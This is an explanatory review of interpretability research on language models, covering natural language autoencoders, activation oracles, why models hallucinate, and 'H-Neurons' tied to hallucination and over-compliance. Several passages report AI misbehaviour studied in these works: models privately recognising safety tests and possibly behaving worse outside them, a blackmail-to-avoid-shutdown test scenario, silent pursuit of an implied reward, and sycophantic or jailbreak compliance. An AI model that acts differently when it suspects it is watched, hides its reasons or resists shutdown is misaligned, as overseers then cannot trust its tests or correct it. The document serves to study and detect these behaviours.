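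The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the claims in the explanations with the original texts. It judged 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims to be true, compared with 0.7% of the other NLA's. At the start of reinforcement learning, 21% of the normal NLA's claims had been true, so the training had made its explanations less accurate.

One likely reason is that a single correct detail accounts for most of the FVE. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

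Training removed some kinds of useless text. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every starting explanation, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Training is less likely to remove a false statement that varies with the activation, since that can help the reconstructor.

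Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the experiment used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard setup. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are true much more often. According to the MATS researchers, 64% of its claims about a text's theme are true, compared with 28% of those that name a person or thing and 24% of those that give a finer detail. Yet its reconstruction score (FVE) was 0.61, lower than either Qwen version's, so a developer can't use these scores to decide which of two NLAs makes more accurate claims.

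Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out a flaw in the objective. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, even when an explanation fits many activations. If activations were points on a map, one explanation might fit two points, a mile east and a mile west of the town hall, while another fits two points a mile north and a mile south. The best single guess for both is the town hall, with the same error, so the score can't distinguish the explanations even though they describe different activations. They propose scoring an explanation by the whole range of activations it fits. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information while slowing the growth of invented claims.

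Other researchers have concentrated on testing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test whether an NLA can reveal, for instance, that a model has made something up without saying so. All their scores improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. They also changed the method to produce fewer false claims, and extended it to read several layers and positions at once.

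### Trusting themes over details

NLA explanations can include invented details, or confabulations. The explanations for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the explanation included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Confabulations are usually related to the subject. When they concern the text, an investigator can easily catch them by reading it.

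Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims in the explanations from false ones. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to use for judging a single claim. They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several of these tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared at only one.

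According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, the company's investigators read the explanations for themes, give little weight to single statements, and try to confirm a finding by another method before they fully trust it.

That is sensible, but the team could only measure accuracy for claims about the text, because it has no known correct answers for claims about what the model was thinking. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same verbalizer produces every explanation. If it tends to misinterpret a certain kind of activation, it may repeat the same mistake across explanations.

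An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect one another and the output, can settle some of these doubts. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the investigators had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the investigators concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The investigators then traced the answer with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and these influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This supports the account of where the answer came from, but it is weaker evidence about whether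 the model meant to deceive anyone.

The team can also test an explanation by editing it. In the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two outputs as a steering direction. When they added it at the line break, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". However, the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

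A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the answer. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) implied a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or when steered with a random direction, so the explanations evidently contained information about something that affects the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

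Training and running an NLA takes a lot of computing. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer conversations, which rules out reading every token while a model trains. A probe or an SAE takes much less computing to run. An NLA's explanations also depend on the choice of layer. In a test on a model with a planted flaw, whether they mentioned the root cause depended on which layer was used.

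### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested, since it may behave differently in real use. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 represented the situation as a test without writing that it was one.

One test checked whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the explanations showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems used to measure coding ability, and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

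To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA explain each one. A second model graded the explanations, and a transcript counted if at least one of its explanations was graded positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

Under this rule, even rare positive explanations can flag many transcripts. If they were scattered at random, a rate of about one in 290 would flag 16% of transcripts. Choosing 10 tokens or 500 would have given a different percentage. *Evaluation Awareness* discusses the system card (the developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests at release) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. These notes show how much the percentage also depends on the unit counted. In about 29% of transcripts, internal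 analysis found signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test, but awareness that appeared only in the activations was found in 6.5% of individual turns.

Comparing the percentages with those from real use is more informative than looking at them alone, but only if the texts are similar, so ordinary chat is a poor comparison for the two coding tests. The team also checked 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The NLA flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is clearly above that range, but the 16% on the other test is only just above it.

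The measure also changed as expected when the researchers altered the model's activations or its prompts. On all six tests they tried, the NLA figure rose when they steered the model towards representing its situation as a test and fell when they steered it away. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests, the figure stayed the same or fell on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

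So the NLA does detect something connected with being tested, though it may be weaker than a belief. Some explanations of SWE-bench transcripts named the benchmark. This could mean that the model had concluded it was in a test, or only that its activations encoded the typical format of a SWE-bench problem. The verbalizer, itself a copy of Claude, could have inferred the benchmark's name from that format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than it would be if the verbalizer could read the whole transcript, but they don't rule it out.

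The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected Opus 4.6's suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing. The remark took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed it. But sampling can't explain why even the explanations of tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. The team recommends using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

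Finding out whether recognising a test changed what the model did requires an intervention, because the figures alone don't show this. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports suppressing several directions associated with being tested. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, while suppressing the others or random directions had much smaller effects. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Another explanation Anthropic offers is that checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would do the same with real users.

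### Asking an activation a question

An investigator doesn't choose what an NLA's output mentions. To ask something specific, the investigator can use an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An investigator passes that model's activations to the oracle and asks what the word is.

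Oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know, and they are useful when an investigator has a specific suspicion. In the language-switching case, an investigator would first have had to think of asking about the user's native language. A question can also suggest its own answer, so an oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian may answer yes because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%.

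Activation oracles also make things up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy partial remedy, asking the same question repeatedly and keeping an answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers had to match, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items met that threshold.

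With both tools, a good answer may not depend on the model's thinking at all. An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text, so an oracle can reconstruct roughly what the text said and answer from that. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) concludes that existing tests can't show where such answers come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. A developer should therefore give an ordinary model the transcript and ask it the same question, to see whether the activations add anything. Bauer and colleagues report that in many settings an investigator can get the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

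## Why models answer when they do not know

An invented fact usually reads like a true one, so the text of a hallucination seldom shows why the model answered at all. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The model apparently had no reliable answer to either question, but it declined to answer only the second.

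Language models guess by default. A base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, will continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with some sport, because that is how such sentences continue. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku this prompt without the chat format, it answered pickleball. In the chat format, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Developers fine-tune chat models to say when they do not know something. The team therefore looked for the part of the computation that produces such replies, and for what had happened to it in the Karpathy answer.

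### Mapping the steps to one answer

An attribution graph shows which features led to one output token and how those features affected each other. To draw one, the Anthropic team first trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward layers, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. These features can represent steps in the calculation because the second network, unlike an SAE, computes what the feed-forward layers would have added to an activation.

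For each prompt, the team copies the original model's attention pattern and adds a correction wherever the second network's output differs from the original's. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. Positive contributions make the feature more active and negative ones suppress it. The team drops the small contributions and manually groups features with similar meanings.

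The graph describes the second network, so it provides only hypotheses about how Haiku itself works. The team tests each one by changing features in Haiku, as it did for the Dallas question. The graphs also show which active features produced an answer, but not why a feature that would have prevented it stayed inactive. This limitation matters for hallucinations, so the team compared questions that Haiku refused with similar ones that it answered.

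### A refusal that is on by default

When the team asked Haiku in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport pushed it towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology. Some of the input to the "can't answer" features came from features that are active on almost any message to the assistant, which suggests that refusal is the default. They also received input from features for unfamiliar names. The words of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names had activated these, so the model seems to treat any name as unfamiliar until something suppresses that response.

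When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated other features that represent a known person or a known answer, and these suppressed the can't-answer features.

Several of the same known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. The team's explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to switch off the refusal even though the model lacked the fact. Once Haiku had begun to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess.

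A weak signal can be enough to turn off a refusal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the can't-answer features receive +3 from the chat format and +2 from an unfamiliar name, and are active whenever the total is above zero. For Batkin, the total is 5. Jordan's name removes the +2 and contributes −6, so the total is −3. If Karpathy's name also removes the +2 but contributes only −4, the total is −1, so the features are still inactive and the model does not refuse.

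The team then changed how active these features were. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess, and doing the same on the Batson question also made it hallucinate. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced hesitant words such as "Hypothetical". On the Karpathy question, suppressing them made the can't-answer features more active, and with enough suppression Haiku refused. This last result is the most useful for diagnosis, because the suppression removed a false answer that Haiku had given on its own.

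Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, which doesn't fit the proposed explanation. The interesting effects generally required changes that were large compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, and the team concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism. The answer about Karpathy's paper is also only one hallucination, so the study doesn't show how many others have the same cause.

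### Recognising names in Gemma

The Anthropic study built on Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the base model complete facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each SAE feature by its activity at the last token of the name:

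score for "known" = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They reversed the subtraction to score features for unknown names. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories and chose the highest-ranked, so that a feature that recognised only films would not be chosen. The chosen known-name feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

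The team used these features to steer the chat version of the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% in every category. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent a birth date for a basketball player who doesn't exist. The team also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

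Google had trained the SAEs on the base model, before any fine-tuning on refusals, yet the features changed how often the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reuses a recognition mechanism already in the base model. If they are right, a developer who finds this mechanism failing may have to look for the cause in the base model's training text as well as in the fine-tuning data.

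Recognizing a name also affects how the model retrieves facts about it. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads fetch an attribute, such as a film's director, and move it to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it.

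### Whether the model ordinarily uses these features

Ferrando and colleagues steered with additions about twice as long as the activation itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at values that occur naturally. They paired a question about a known name with one about an unknown name, copied the feature's value from the second into the first, and calculated

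share reproduced = rise in abstention after copying ÷ natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known names and 70% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value from the unknown-name questions to the known-name questions raises abstention on the latter from 10% to 13%, the feature reproduces 3 of the 60 percentage points separating the two rates, or 5% of the difference.

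Che and Li confirmed that strong steering with the unknown-name feature makes the model abstain, but copying natural values of either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Gemma also answers more accurately when a question uses the common name of a person or thing than when it uses a rare alias, and copying the known-name feature's value from the common name to the alias didn't recover the lost accuracy. A separate direction for refusal did change behaviour at natural values, so the method can detect real effects.

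The model may represent familiarity with more than one feature. Che and Li therefore tested the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value into a question strongly increased abstention, but removing it from a question about an unknown name had little effect. In Gemma, removing it had the larger effect. So both models represent familiarity in a way that can affect refusals, but the published features play at best a small part in whether Gemma ordinarily answers. The experiments on Haiku also used strong interventions, so the features they changed may likewise play only a small part in its ordinary behavior.

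A model may also recognise that a name is fake and answer anyway. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made words that begin a refusal less likely. When the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the activation in a late layer already predicted "Nor", the start of the invented name, with a probability of about 99%, and the signal that the name was fake was small by comparison.

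### Models in which answering comes first

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that a model's default can be to answer rather than refuse. On 784 factual questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. Every refusal was to a question about something after the model's training data ended. The model never refused questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) contained a feature for beginning a refusal, but Kazei found none for making something up. On this evidence, Qwen answers unless a cue such as a recent date triggers a refusal. Not finding a feature for making things up is only weak evidence that the model lacks one, because Kazei searched a single SAE at one layer, and it captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

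Kazei also compared steering with forcing the model's opening words. Adding the refusal direction made 97% to 100% of the wrong answers begin with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing any activation, also produced refusals about a third of the time, so the direction evidently controlled little beyond the opening words. A developer who reports that steering reduces hallucinations should run the same comparison.

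In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights faced questions with no definite answer, or with the necessary information missing from the text supplied. For each question, the researchers calculated a margin from the model's scores just before it began to reply:

margin = highest score for a word that begins an answer − highest score for a word that begins an abstention

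The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or above. The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from each attention unit and feed-forward layer, and Nguyen and colleagues found that typically about 5% of these components largely determined it. Those that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

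This looks more like Kazei's description of Qwen than Anthropic's of Haiku, although the questions were of a different kind. It also complicates Kazei's suggestion that fine-tuning sets the default. Kazei classes Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because, when asked about recent events, it refuses 97.5% of the questions it can't answer correctly. But Nguyen and colleagues describe ten models, including the same Llama, as answering first and correcting later. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that refusal comes first inside the model.

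The activations of these components also held information that the model did not use. A small classifier trained on these activations was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at deciding whether to answer or abstain. It cut the number of needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, and the gains carried over to models with 27 to 35 billion weights.

None of these studies repeats the Haiku experiment on a newer Claude. Tests that examine only outputs show that larger models still have trouble with unfamiliar names. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that could not exist. For tasks that are impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in those with at least 80 billion weights. For plausible names of things that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest models still invented code for nonexistent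 JavaScript and Rust packages in 85% of cases. Perhaps models treat a correctly spelled name made of common words as familiar enough that they don't refuse, but testing outputs alone can't establish that.

### False answers that look like recall

A model asked where Barack Obama was born might wrongly answer Chicago, which its training text often mentions alongside him. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this an associated hallucination in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland, and nothing in its training connects the two, that is an unassociated hallucination. They argue that an associated hallucination comes from the same process as a correct answer, so a probe on the model's activations may detect whether the model is recalling something but not whether the answer is right.

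To separate the two kinds, the team had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements. They blocked attention to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed a false answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Attention to the name was similar for correct answers and associated hallucinations, which is expected because the team used attention to sort the answers. Other measurements provide more independent evidence. Corrupting the activations at the name, or at the last token, strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations but had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25, the last-token activations for correct answers and for associated hallucinations varied widely from question to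 question, and the two groups largely overlapped, while those for unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster.

This overlap makes associated hallucinations hard to detect. The best probe separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 93%, but associated ones with only 69%. Using the model's probability for its answer instead gave 86% for unassociated hallucinations and 49%, no better than guessing, for associated ones. Results were similar for a second model, Mistral 7B.

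Even the 93% may be due in large part to the choice of names. The number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which is measured without using the model's activations, separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 87%. The probe that Seo and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that kind to only 33%.

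Associated hallucinations made up 16% of the false answers overall and about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, which users are probably more likely to ask about and where they are probably more likely to believe the reply. These shares depend on the team's threshold, which was the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so the same test would count them as unassociated. The 69% also shows that associated hallucinations still differ somewhat from correct answers inside the model.

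The paper falsely attributed to Karpathy was probably an associated hallucination, since the model linked a famous deep-learning paper to a famous deep-learning researcher. If so, the Anthropic account explains why Haiku didn't refuse, and Cheang and colleagues explain why the answer would be hard to catch afterwards. In both accounts, the internal signal reflects familiarity more than truth. The known-answer features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a trace of the missing fact may have been present, as the 69% suggests.

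The default-refusal account explains less when a chat model invents facts about a completely unfamiliar person, because an unfamiliar name should leave the refusal on. The refusal may be too weak in that model, or, as in Qwen, it may never have been the default. Cheang and colleagues studied only short factual completions, so their two categories don't cover errors in long answers. The categories also don't cover answers that the model itself represents as made up. Their main doubt is whether a signal tracks recall or truth, and it also applies to the individual neurons that outside researchers have associated with hallucination.

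### Why training produces models that guess

Lindsey, Ferrando and Cheang all study what happens inside a trained model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why training produces models that guess, and their answer doesn't require analysis of a model's internals.

The first part concerns base models. Let V be the set of valid statements that a model might plausibly write, including admissions of ignorance, and let E be the set of false ones. Use the model as a judge by accepting a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Then test the judge on a mixture, half valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

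share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of its training text. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero.

The judge can err by accepting a false statement, which means the model must write that statement fairly often, or by rejecting a true one, which means the model has given it a low probability. A calibrated model still gives the rejected statements, as a group, about the same total probability they have in real text. When the group contains far more falsehoods than truths, most of that probability goes to falsehoods. For a birthday the model has never read, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model has no way to tell them apart.

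The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that this doesn't explain invented references. Published papers, presumably including Karpathy's, usually appear in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store references.

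Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. It also argues that developers choose between models using tests that discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always the better strategy. Only one of ten popular benchmarks the team checked gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly everything, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

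Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so with a penalty of 3 points the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

In the 2026 study, the team tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They also tried a remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A company that ranked models by accuracy would therefore have rejected the remedy. When the team included the scoring rule in the questions, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty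 for wrong answers.

Without the remedy, telling GPT-5 that a wrong answer would lose 1 point raised its average score, with that penalty applied, from 0.05 to 0.18. So some of its guessing came from how it interpreted the task, not from an inability to judge its own answers. But that ability has limits. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

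These experiments show that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy. Because they changed the questions rather than the training, they don't show how much today's hallucination rates would fall if developers trained and selected models under different scoring.

### What a developer would do differently

A developer who accepted the Anthropic account would check whether the known-answer features were active during a false answer and whether suppressing them restored the refusal. If so, the developer could fine-tune the model on questions about obscure details of famous people, where recognising the name does not reliably mean knowing the answer. Similarly, according to Kazei, Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly.

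The results of Cheang and colleagues suggest that such training may not carry over to new associated hallucinations. The researchers recommend checking answers against an outside source, for example by looking facts up, and reporting a detector's accuracy separately for the two kinds of hallucination. A developer persuaded by Kalai and colleagues would instead change the scoring used to train and choose models, which doesn't require knowing which features were responsible.

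These explanations are compatible, since training that rewards guessing could well produce a refusal that is too easy to switch off. A developer could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model, rewarding both for accuracy but penalising only the second for wrong answers, and then asking both about people like Karpathy. If the penalty works through the mechanism found in Haiku, a merely familiar name should suppress the can't-answer features less in the second copy. If the second copy instead abstains more on every question, including those it used to get right, the penalty has made it more cautious but no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

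## Hallucination neurons as an outside discovery

In December 2025, six researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported in *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that they could predict when a model will hallucinate from fewer than one in a thousand of its neurons. They also claimed that changing these neurons changes how readily the model goes along with its user, that the neurons form before fine-tuning, and that hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have a common cause. They studied only open-weight models, so other outsiders could check the work, and several groups did in 2026. Whether the models' developers should have found the neurons first depends on how much of what the paper claims is true.

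### Choosing a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands

The team began with TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. They asked a model each question ten times, with some randomness so that the answers could differ. They kept only the questions that it got right all ten times, or wrong all ten times without declining to answer. This gave 1,000 examples of each kind and excluded errors that came from a single random word choice. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer, such as a person's name.

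Next, the team measured how much each neuron contributed at those words. Activation values alone would be misleading, because a neuron's effect also depends on the length of the fixed vector that it adds, its output vector. The team therefore used a ratio called CETT:

CETT = length of (neuron's activation × its output vector) ÷ length of the layer's whole feed-forward output

Suppose a layer's output at one token is (6, 8), which has length 10. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.3, 0.4) adds (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so its CETT is 0.1. Another neuron has an activation of 20, but its output vector is (0.003, 0.004). It adds (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1, so its CETT is 0.01.

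CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", and the measure comes from research on making models faster. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) used it to estimate how much of a layer's output would be lost if software skipped every neuron with a small contribution. In Llama 2 7B, skipping the smallest 70% gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered test scores by only about 1%. Gao and colleagues applied the ratio to one neuron at a time. The ratio ignores direction, so a neuron that adds (−0.6, −0.8) in the example also scores 0.1, although it works against the rest of the layer. A high CETT shows that a neuron contributes a lot, but not how it affects the answer.

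The team averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer words, and separately over the other words in the response. They then trained a classifier to separate the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true responses. This discouraged it from choosing neurons that are active whenever a model names something. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each neuron's CETT, x, a weight, θ, and turns the total into a probability:

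probability of hallucination = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The second term is an L1 penalty. A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if that weight improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds, so nearly all the weights end up at exactly zero. The team called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

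λ determines how many neurons remain. The team chose the value that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons switched off. The second score favours neurons the model can lose without harm, so if a model still answers trivia well without its H-Neurons, that is partly because of how the team picked them.

### Predicting false answers

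For comparison, the team trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both classifiers on new TriviaQA responses and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | TriviaQA: H-Neurons / random | Invented things: H-Neurons / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
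| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The TriviaQA test had equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.02 per thousand is about nine of 458,752 neurons, and the classifier using just those neurons reached 70.1%. Although the team had trained the classifiers only on trivia, they also worked on biomedical questions, with accuracy between 66.0% and 75.5%, compared with 52.8% to 66.9% for random neurons.

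Gao and colleagues conclude that the H-Neurons detect both failed recall and pure invention, which holds for five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons did worse on invented things than the random neurons did, and worse than random guessing would on a balanced test.

It is less clear what the classifiers detect. The neurons may respond to how familiar a subject is, since questions that a model gets right ten times out of ten are probably about better-known subjects than those it always gets wrong. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, and the probe that Seo and colleagues tested had the same problem.

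### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, the team multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 as the model answered. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 triples its contribution. They then ran four tests of whether the model gives in when it shouldn't.

The first test used questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers, and counted how often the model answered without correcting it. The second supplied a passage containing a false statement and counted how often the model followed it. In the third, a simulated user responded to a correct answer by saying it didn't seem right, and the team counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The fourth paired 390 harmful requests with jailbreak prompts.

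In all four tests, compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, presumably in percentage points per unit of scaling. If so, tripling the neurons' activity raised compliance by five or six points. But in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased.

Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. On this view, inventing a fact is one way to give people the answer they seem to want. In the default-refusal account, by contrast, a model answers when a familiar name switches off its refusal.

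The scaling experiments are weaker evidence than the detection results. The team compared H-Neurons with random neurons when testing detection, but describes no such comparison for scaling. Tripling the activity of any set of neurons might disturb a model enough to make it refuse less. In the second test, the model is told to answer from the passage it is given, so following the passage is arguably what the user wanted. None of the four tests measures how often a model gets ordinary factual questions wrong, the kind of error the team used to find the neurons. The paper says that simply turning the neurons up or down doesn't give effective control, because a model must also remain helpful.

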